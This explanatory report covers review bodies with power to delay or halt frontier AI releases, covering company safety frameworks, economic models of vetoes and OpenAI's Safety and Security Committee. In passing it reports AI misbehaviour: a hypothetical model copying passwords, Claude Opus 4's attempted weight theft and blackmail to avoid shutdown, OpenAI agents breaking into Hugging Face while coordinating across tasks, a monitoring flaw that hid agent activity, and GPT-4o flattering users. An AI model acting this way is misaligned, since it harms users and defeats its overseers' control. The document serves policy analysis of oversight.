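# Independent review bodies with power to delay or halt frontier AI releases

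## What does it mean for an outside body to be able to stop an AI release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Releasing it means making it available to people outside the company that built it. In most cases that company alone judges whether the model is safe enough. A review body is a person or group other than the company's management that also judges whether the release should go ahead. Many review bodies can only give an opinion, but a few have a veto, meaning they can stop a release against management's wishes.

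Calls for stronger bodies multiplied during 2026. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US government should have legal authority to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). A month later Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would examine models up to 30 days before release, at first only with the developers' consent (TechCentral, *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*). In October 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a call for an independent body, saying voluntary commitments were insufficient (Infostart, 2026, *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because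 he attributed the year's safety incidents mainly to engineering mistakes.

### From training to release

Developers first train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. They then train it further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks, which turns it into an assistant or an agent that can carry out long jobs by itself.

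The company's own staff usually work with the model well before customers do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the strongest systems to appear inside companies first, because a developer that automates its own research can keep extending its lead over rivals, and they think some models may never be released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. A model used this way may be able to access the company's code and the training data of its successors. A reviewer who first sees the model just before release misses this period of internal use.

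The next step is pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one version. Results from automated tests go into a report on the model's capabilities, which is sent to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If it has, staff write a second report listing the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger protections.

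The protections have to work against both malicious users and misalignment, where a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. A misaligned model can do harm even when nobody asks it to.

Meta lists five kinds of deployment: internal, limited, controlled, closed and open. In a closed release, users typically reach the model through servers that the developer can switch off. Nobody can withdraw an open release, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can keep a copy.

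### Who decides, and with what interests

The procedure just described is OpenAI's own. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counts twelve developers that have published a policy of this type. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside management. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

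These executives are also responsible for revenue and for the company's competitive position. A delay costs them money now, while the harm suggested by a doubtful test result may never happen, and if it does, much of it will fall on strangers. They therefore have a reason to order another test when the result is bad and to stop testing when it is good. The evidence is inconclusive enough to let them do this. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it decides whether a threshold has been crossed by weighing all the evidence together.

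OpenAI's rules also let it lower its protections if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while careless ones continued. That may be true, but it is also easy for a company competing with other developers to believe.

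Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. This duty does not give anyone outside the company a say over a particular release.

AI companies sometimes choose caution themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra, and it slowed development and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the company's Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient, and it set out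 a plan to limit the most advanced cyber functions at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI then released Astra, which its *Safety overview* described as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI held back its own product for several weeks, but it also set the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and designed and approved the safeguards.

### Three versions of one bad release

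A hypothetical company, Halden, is about to release a model that runs software projects unattended. On long jobs, the model sometimes copies customers' passwords to an outside server because this speeds up the work.

Suppose that Halden's tests all use short jobs, and none of them reveals the problem. Management then releases the model with an undetected danger, meaning that no one involved has any evidence of it.

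Now suppose a tester runs longer jobs, sees the copying in 3 runs out of 2,000 and writes to management. The managers read her memo, decide that a fault in the test software explains the result, and release on schedule. This is a discounted warning, in which decision-makers receive evidence of danger but judge the evidence too weak or the danger too unlikely to act on.

Or suppose the managers believe her. They expect some customers to lose passwords, but they knowingly accept that risk and release now because a rival launches on Thursday. They plan a repair for next month.

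A reviewer with a veto would face a different task in each version. If the tests missed the danger, the veto is useless by itself, because a reviewer who reads the same clean results will also approve the release. Only longer or different tests would help. If the managers discounted a warning, a reviewer with no stake in the launch date might take the three runs more seriously, and the value of the veto depends on how often that reviewer is right when the managers are wrong. If the managers knowingly accepted the risk, persuasion will probably fail because they already know what the reviewer would tell them, so the reviewer needs an order that binds them or a threat that they fear.

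Real events are harder to sort. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. That is close to an undetected danger, although it arose in testing rather than from a release. The case of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is less clear. The company's own report described the model's attempts to steal its weights and to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, write that Anthropic judged these findings not to amount to major new risks, yet added stronger protections anyway. Some warnings deserve to be discounted, so an outsider needs records of what managers knew and thought at the time to tell a mistaken judgement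 from a sound one, or from a risk that managers privately believed was real but took anyway. Companies seldom publish those records.

### The scale of powers

A review body may hold one or several of the following powers, which run from the weakest to the strongest.

- The power to be informed. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what information about those deployments the developers must disclose. Early notice has practical uses even so. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) points out that evaluators can plan their work if they know when training will end, and that governments can prepare cybersecurity and police responses.
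- Advisory power, the right to recommend while someone else decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this.
- The power to publish. Anthropic's version 3.0 lets external reviewers of its risk reports make their disagreements public, apart from confidential details. The company asks for their comments within 30 days of receiving a report, and by then its executives have normally approved it.
- The power to delay, which holds a release until the developer meets stated conditions. Much depends here on the default rule, that is, on what happens if the reviewer stays silent or misses the deadline. Where silence means release, an understaffed reviewer lets models through by accident. Where silence means no release, the same reviewer blocks them by accident.
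- The power to refuse, which is the veto proper. Several parties can share it. A bill that Anthropic is promoting would have an evaluator report a grave danger to the US Department of Commerce within 72 hours; the department would take the evidence to a federal judge, and the judge would decide whether to halt the release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.
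- The power to withdraw a model already released. TechCentral treats the shutdown of the model Fable 5 in mid-2026 as proof that Washington can switch off a leading model overnight. Against an open release such an order comes too late, because the copies are already out.

### How a veto can be empty

A body can have the formal power to stop a release but be unable to use it. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions on releases. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed this but asked how to ensure that the board would be kept informed and could overrule leadership in practice. Management might inform the board too late or send it an overly reassuring summary. The veto might cover public release but not internal deployment. Someone else might have a right of override, meaning they can approve a release after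 the review body has refused it. The body's members might also owe their seats to the person they would have to refuse.

A company can also change a voluntary rule before the rule constrains it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with narrower ones, such as a pledge to delay while Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this freedom does not let anyone outside the company require a pause.

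In May 2026, the White House considered vetting AI models before release, but the plan did not necessarily include blocking any of them. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that vetting without blocking would not be meaningful oversight. She is right about the reviewers' formal power, but a published objection from them might still alarm customers or legislators enough to delay a release.

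### Four questions to ask of any review body

Any account of what the review body can order must specify exactly which models and which stage the order covers, who may override it, and what the default rule is.

An outside body's review depends on what information it can get. A reviewer who works from a company's summary may miss a warning that the people who wrote the summary discounted. Access to the model, raw test results and records of internal use would let the reviewer check for such warnings directly. Hatheway notes that organisations without a relationship with the developers often cannot get full access to models and training data.

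A review body's independence depends partly on who appoints, pays and removes its members. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* questions the independence of OpenAI's board-level safety committee because its members also sit on the main board. METR receives computing credits from developers it works with, and the bill that Anthropic is promoting would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence. These arrangements don't prove bias, but they give the company under review leverage over the reviewer.

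One way to judge whether a review body can stop a release is to look at whether it has ever refused one and what happened afterward. A record without refusals is hard to interpret. Perhaps no dangerous model came up, the developer fixed problems early because it expected a refusal, or the reviewer did not dare to refuse. A refusal that management obeyed despite some harm to the business is much better evidence of power than any charter.

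The bodies that now review frontier models differ widely on all four counts. A board safety committee consists of company directors who oversee the company's safety decisions. A benefit trust consists of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. An advisory panel consists of experts whom the company consults and may ignore. Outside evaluators are private organisations or researchers that test models with the developer's permission. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Government testers are public institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, that examine models largely under voluntary agreements. Governments with legal power over models can order a company to hold one back or withdraw it, even if the company never agreed to a review.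 The advisers and regulators who judge new drugs, nuclear reactors, space launches and gene therapy trials have much longer records.

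## When does a reviewer with a veto change the decision?

A veto changes the decision only when the reviewer would decide differently from the developer. The two may give different weight to the harm a disaster would cause, or they may disagree about how likely it is. The worked examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate the danger of any real model.

### The range in which a veto matters

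Suppose a release would earn a developer 10, and a disaster would cost it 100 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Let p be the probability that the release leads to disaster. The developer's expected loss is 100 × p, so releasing pays if p is below 10%. But a disaster would also hurt people who have no stake in the company. Suppose the total damage, including their losses, is 1,000. A reviewer who weighs all of that damage against the same gain of 10 would approve the release only if p is below 1%.

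The veto changes the outcome only when the risk is between 1% and 10%. Below that range the developer and the reviewer both want to release the model, and above it both want to hold it back. At 5%, the developer expects to gain 5 from a release while everyone taken together expects to lose 40, so a refusal saves 40. At 1.5%, a refusal saves only 5.

The ends of this range can move. If users would benefit greatly from the model, the reviewer should count that too. A total gain of 50 would raise the reviewer's limit to 5%. If courts made the developer pay 500 after a disaster, its own limit would fall to 2%, and the veto would change few decisions. Customers can also push a developer towards caution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which firms that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it misbehaves. These firms will pay more for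 a safer model, which gives its provider a reason to invest in safety. But strangers harmed by the model don't pay for access, so their losses need not affect the price.

Now suppose nobody has run the test that would expose a flaw. The true probability of damage is 5%, but the evidence leads both sides to estimate 0.1%. The reviewer sees an expected loss of 1 against a gain of 10 and approves. Caring ten times as much about the damage doesn't change the decision, because the estimate is fifty times too low.

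### What a second approval adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how organisations combine the judgements of people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve it alone. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

A developer and a reviewer with a veto form a two-level hierarchy. Suppose each approves 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones.

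| Who must approve | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 20% | 90% |
| The developer and an independent reviewer | 4% | 81% |
| The developer and a reviewer who copies it three times in four | 16% | about 88% |

Out of 100 dangerous models, the developer passes 20, and an independent reviewer passes a fifth of those, or 4. A reviewer who copies the developer's verdict on 15 of the 20 and judges only 5 afresh passes 1 of those 5, so 16 are released. The copying reviewer has a quarter of the effect of an independent one. It catches 4 dangerous models instead of 16, and wrongly stops about 2 safe models instead of 9. The review may still take as long and cost as much.

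A reviewer can repeat the developer's judgments without being lazy or corrupt. A reviewer who trained in the same laboratories may share the developer's belief that a strange result usually means a broken test. The two then make the same mistake on the same models, even if they never speak to each other.

A reviewer also catches fewer of the developer's mistakes when both rely on the same test results. Suppose that 15 of the 100 dangerous models look safe in every test the developer runs, so everyone who reads the results passes them. The developer also wrongly passes 5 of the other 85, for the same total of 20 missed models as before. An independent reviewer reading the same results will catch nearly all of those 5 but none of the 15. More reviewers won't catch the 15 either unless someone runs a different test.

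According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have typically tested models through an external interface, without access to the systems in which the developer's own staff use them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's software to misclassify the agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a reviewer who only read Anthropic's model tests would have had little chance of finding it.

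The number of approvals required also matters. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out how many evaluators an organisation should have, weighing better decisions against the cost of further evaluation. The industry as a whole looks more like a polyarchy, since each company can release by itself and a veto over one doesn't stop another. If two developers build models with the same dangerous ability and each independently approves its own 20% of the time, at least one of the models is released 36% of the time.

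### What the developer chooses to show

So far we have assumed that the reviewer sees everything the developer sees, but in practice the developer often decides what to hand over. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed this situation as a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker but cannot lie about them. Milgrom proved that under certain conditions the party reveals everything that matters, including facts that hurt its case.

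Suppose a developer's tests put p at 0.2%, 0.8%, 2% or 5%, each equally likely, and the reviewer demands costlier protections the higher p seems to be. If the developer publishes nothing, a trusting reviewer would assume the average, 2%. Developers with results of 0.2% or 0.8% therefore publish to avoid looking worse than they are. The remaining developers have either 2% or 5%, so the reviewer would now assume 3.5% for any that stay silent, and the developer with 2% publishes too. Only the developer with 5% gains nothing by publishing, so the reviewer can infer that a silent developer's result is 5%. Milgrom calls the reviewer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the developer's best response to it is no better than full disclosure.

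The argument holds only if communication is free and the reviewer can detect that something is missing. Milgrom points out that the second condition amounts to assuming the decision-maker can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reviewer of AI models usually cannot, because a developer that ran 40 tests and handed over 25 looks the same as one that ran only 25. Milgrom suggested studying the case in which nobody can verify the number of facts, but he did not pursue it.

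*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains what happens when tests are sometimes inconclusive. Sellers with good results announce them, while those with bad results stay silent and pass for sellers whose tests were inconclusive. Suppose 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous and half of all tests are inconclusive. Fifty developers then have nothing to report, and 5 of their models are dangerous. Another 5 developers know that their models are dangerous and stay silent. Of the 55 silent developers, 10 have dangerous models, so the reviewer puts the chance of danger at about 18% for each, even though 5 of them know that their own models are dangerous.

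A reviewer with limited attention can also miss problems. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman shows the most favourable items. The buyer knows this and assumes that the missing items are no better than the worst one shown. A reviewer who reads the five best results out of 200 can likewise assume that the other 195 are no better than the worst of the five, but still cannot tell whether they are mediocre or alarming.

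These gaps also occur in practice. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that sellers delay or bury bad news, or make their products harder to understand, and that AI suppliers can advertise good benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes became deceptive and aggressive, and Microsoft never published a report on what had happened. In their earlier paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to disclose the results of attempts to break their safeguards if those results reveal weaknesses. Even an outside assessment may go unpublished, because, as *Embedded Assessments* mentions, contract clauses could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Outsiders who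 know that an assessment began can draw conclusions from the missing report, but they can't do so if the assessment's existence is secret.

One remedy is to set the tests in advance. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes that a regulator approve a developer's plan before training and decide on certification afterward, once the developer's evidence of compliance has been verified. If the plan listed every test, the regulator would notice a missing result. If the default were also that a model could not be released without the full set of results, the developer would gain nothing by withholding one, much as in Milgrom's first game.

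Adding informants is a less reliable remedy. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when informed parties lose something by disclosing what they know, each may reveal less because it expects others to speak. The decision-maker can then end up knowing less than with fewer sources. When the parties instead lose something by concealing information, the effect can reverse, with more disclosure by one encouraging more by the others. This is a reason to pair a veto with penalties for hiding results.

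### Whether developers take less care

A developer that knows someone else will check its work may check less itself. This is a serious objection, and its force depends on how independent the reviewer is. Suppose the developer relaxes and now passes 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%. An independent reviewer who passes a fifth of the dangerous models it receives brings the total down to 8%. That is twice the 4% in the earlier example but much lower than the 20% released by a careful developer working alone. If the reviewer instead copies the developer's verdict three times in four, 32% of dangerous models get out, and the public would have been safer without the review.

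With the copying reviewer, the public is worse off than with no reviewer once the developer's own failure rate rises above 25%. With the independent reviewer, the developer would have to pass every dangerous model before the result was as bad as having no reviewer.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states a similar condition for insurers. Insurance gives customers less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage, so insurers reduce overall risk only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The paper distinguishes how much a company does from how carefully it does it, like how many miles someone drives and how carefully they drive them. Insurers find care harder to assess. The same is probably true of a safety reviewer, who can count a developer's releases more easily than judge how hard its staff looked for flaws.

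A review body's approval may reduce the developer's liability for a disaster, even though the body, unlike an insurer, pays none of the damages. If courts halved the damages because a review body had cleared the model, the developer's private loss in the first example would fall from 100 to 50, and the highest risk of disaster it would accept would rise from 10% to 20%. Approval should therefore not excuse the developer from liability.

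Review can also lead developers to take more care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines lead companies to invest more in safety, although these measures reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. This result comes from a mathematical model of profit-seeking firms, not from observation of AI companies. The mechanism is still plausible, and it applies to a veto too, because a developer that expects a careful reviewer to refuse a carelessly developed model also expects to lose the whole gain from releasing it.

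### Which models reach the reviewer

A veto can affect products the reviewer never sees, because developers consider the likely decision when choosing what to submit. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this process and compares the model with data on American drug approvals.

In the model, a firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. The firm can run up to two tests, which cost money and have a public result of success or failure. Along the way, it may submit the product, test again or give up. A promising product meets the regulator's standard after one success, while a weaker one needs two.

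Firms with no successes never submit, and the regulator approves any product with two. Products with a single success are harder to judge because the regulator often cannot tell whether they are weak. It refuses some of these submissions, just often enough that a firm with a weak product gains nothing by submitting instead of testing again or giving up. Firms do not submit the worst products, but the regulator still approves some that fall just short of the standard.

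A reviewer can also learn from when a firm submits. Firms with the best private knowledge and early results tend to submit first, while the rest withdraw or keep testing in the hope of a better record. A firm that keeps paying for expensive tests shows confidence in its product, but when tests are cheap, a long delay before submission can be a bad sign. Many automated tests of AI models are probably cheap, so a developer's claim to have tested a model for months should not impress a reviewer much.

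Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, or 16.7%, to the Food and Drug Administration, and had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved. Many of those drugs surely failed for reasons unrelated to the regulator, but a count of refusals covers only submitted drugs, so it can reveal little about the effect of a veto.

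The paper's statistical tests partly supported the theory. The paper treated serious later changes to a drug's label, or the drug's withdrawal or absence from foreign markets, as signs of a bad approval. Among drugs that larger, more experienced firms had developed over a long period, more experience was associated with fewer bad approvals, as the model predicts. The evidence on short development periods was mixed, and one of those comparisons included 18 drugs.

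The model's important assumption that a firm's tests are public does not hold for AI developers, who can repeat a test in private until they like the result. The model also leaves out two options for a developer that expects a refusal because its system's risk is 5% and the reviewer's limit is 1%. The developer can add protections until the risk falls below the limit, which is what the reviewer wants, or it can keep the system for its own staff, where a veto over public release does not apply.

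### What follows for each kind of failure

Finding dangers that every reviewer misses requires new evidence. In the example where 15 dangerous models in 100 look safe to everyone, a different test that exposed half of them would prevent more harm than adding any number of reviewers to read the existing evidence.

When managers discount a warning, they and the reviewer disagree about what the evidence means. In the hypothetical case of the model that copied passwords, Halden's managers blamed the test software for 3 bad runs out of 2,000. Suppose they see a 1% chance that the copying is real, the reviewer sees a 50% chance, and real copying would lead to disaster 40% of the time. Then p, the chance of disaster, is 0.4% for the managers and 20% for the reviewer. Both should want the release if p is 0.4% and want to stop it if p is 20%. They could settle much of the argument by repeating the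 runs with different test software. A power to delay may be enough for that, provided the reviewer learns of the 3 runs and does not share the managers' habit of blaming the software.

Managers who knowingly accept a 5% risk are acting sensibly given the losses they count. If a liability rule made them bear the full loss of 1,000, they might hold the model back without being ordered to. These managers also have the strongest reason to show the reviewer only the tests that suggest a risk of 0.1%. If they succeed, the reviewer will not detect the danger and will approve the release. The veto can stop them only if the reviewer can get the remaining results without their help, or if the rules treat a missing result as a reason to refuse.

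## Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop a model, and has it?

The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow the committee to halt a model's release. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, but outsiders do not know when or why.

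### Two earlier checks

Before the committee existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed that a joint Deployment Safety Board would approve powerful models before release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the board later learned of the tests and did nothing to stop a wider release.

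A dispute about another model, GPT-4 Turbo, arose in 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's lawyer contended that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch, according to Sarkari Forms. Both had reason to be critical of Altman, since McCauley had voted to dismiss him and the lawyer represented Musk.

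Microsoft's admission about India is stronger evidence. The Deployment Safety Board could refuse only what the companies brought to it, and Microsoft could give users a model without asking the board. By the time the board found out, refusing would have meant taking a product away from a partner already using it.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power, because it controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive. It dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Courthouse News notes that Altman was chief executive again in less than a week. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. One witness at the trial said she had understood at the time that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

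The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its employees. They had also told those employees almost nothing about what Altman had concealed. McCauley testified that the board had not been confident it knew enough to make informed decisions, so it may not have had a full case to present.

The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive did not concern the release of a specific model. Dismissal is also a poor substitute for a veto, because removing a chief executive puts the whole company at risk, while delaying one product by a month usually does not. Managers know that directors whose only sanction is dismissal will seldom use it.

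### How the committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of the company's team for controlling highly capable future AI announced they were leaving. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would review. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety practices and make recommendations to the full board, so at first it had only advisory power.

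The review led to changes to the committee in September 2024, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", would have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

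That wording gave the committee the power to delay a release, but left unclear whether the committee could do so if the rest of the board disagreed. By then, the committee had reviewed the safety tests of one model, o1, which OpenAI released.

A year later OpenAI reorganised. Its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. Before going ahead, OpenAI wanted the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had produced concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

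Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the reorganisation, counts 20 concessions by OpenAI, set out in a memorandum with California and a parallel statement from Delaware. In September 2026 the coalition assessed whether OpenAI had kept them. The table gives its verdicts on the clauses most relevant to the committee.

| What the agreements require | Not For Private Gain's verdict |
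|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | Potentially noncompliant, because of the year's incidents |
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions | Presumed compliant, though OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| The committee may require protections, including a halt to a release | Compliant, on the strength of Kolter's testimony |
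| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company board's meetings | Presumed compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge | Potentially noncompliant |

The agreements describe the committee's task as "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" used in developing and deploying models. Delaware's announcement of the deal added that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it. This matters because OpenAI's management writes those thresholds. If the committee could only enforce them, it would have to approve any model that fell just below them, however worrying the model seemed.

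The committee's place in the nonprofit also affects what its members have to consider. An ordinary company director would have to take seriously the money shareholders lose when a release is delayed. Committee members instead owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity.

### The staff panel below it

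The committee reviews models only after the Safety Advisory Group has made its recommendation and management has decided. Much of what committee members learn about a model therefore comes through the people whose judgement they are supposed to check.

OpenAI wrote the current version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs this process, in April 2025, six months before the reorganisation. Not For Private Gain points out that the document does not mention that OpenAI now consists of two entities or that the committee can halt a release. Employees who follow the framework may therefore not know when they need the committee's approval.

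In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to Not For Private Gain, the new policy is weaker than the old one in several ways. It mostly covers models released outside the company, and it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI bypassed the group, it might break its older promise without breaking the policy it designated under SB 53.

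### What the secret documents would settle

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or the nonprofit board's resolution setting out the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions need approval. The agreements refer to "safety and security issues", which might include any decision to train, test or internally use a dangerous model, or might in practice mean only a final check before a public launch.

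They also cannot tell who may override the committee. The nonprofit's full board defined the committee's authority, and a board can often change what it has delegated. If the company defied an order to halt, the nonprofit could try to enforce the contract or remove the company's directors. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be voting on their own seats.

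The default rule is a little clearer. A right of approval suggests that silence means no release, and Kolter's testimony points the same way.

### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

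Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's power works. If releases waited while the committee gathered information, at least some models could not go out until it had finished. Kolter was under oath, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for weaknesses in his account. But Kolter also had a reason to present the committee favourably, because Musk was arguing that the nonprofit had lost control of the business.

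The testimony does not specify how long these delays were. A company would be obeying the committee whether it waited two days for a missing test result or three months while engineers rebuilt a safeguard, but it would give up far more in the second case. The absence of pushback is also ambiguous. Management may have accepted an unwelcome decision, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accommodate.

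It is also unclear whether the committee corrected anyone's judgement. When it asks for more data, it may be looking for dangers that the first tests missed. When it formally asks for a delay, it may believe a warning that managers had discounted, or the managers may already agree that the model needs more work. OpenAI could help clarify this by disclosing the date, length and general reason for each delay, since none of that would help an attacker misuse a model.

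### GPT-4o: a warning from testers

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to check their concern. It released the new version because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

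This is an unusually clear example of a discounted warning. The testers noticed the problem and told the company, but OpenAI gave more weight to numbers that looked better. The committee had by then held its power to delay releases for seven months. In its account, OpenAI treats the launch as the company's own decision. The committee may never have considered it, because the 2024 arrangement promised briefings on "major model releases" and this was an update to a model already in use.

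A veto that applies only to major releases misses small updates, which can change how a product behaves for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI addressed this by letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good. That may work better than sending every update to a committee of part-time directors, but management still makes the decision.

### The Hugging Face incident: warnings during testing

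The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place during a test, so the committee had no release to stop. But its mandate also covers developing models, and it can require protections other than halting a release.

OpenAI discovered the attack late, but Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, suggests that staff had seen signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. As early as May, a team noticed that agents assigned to separate tasks were exchanging messages, but it did not understand the significance. On 27 June, employees responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

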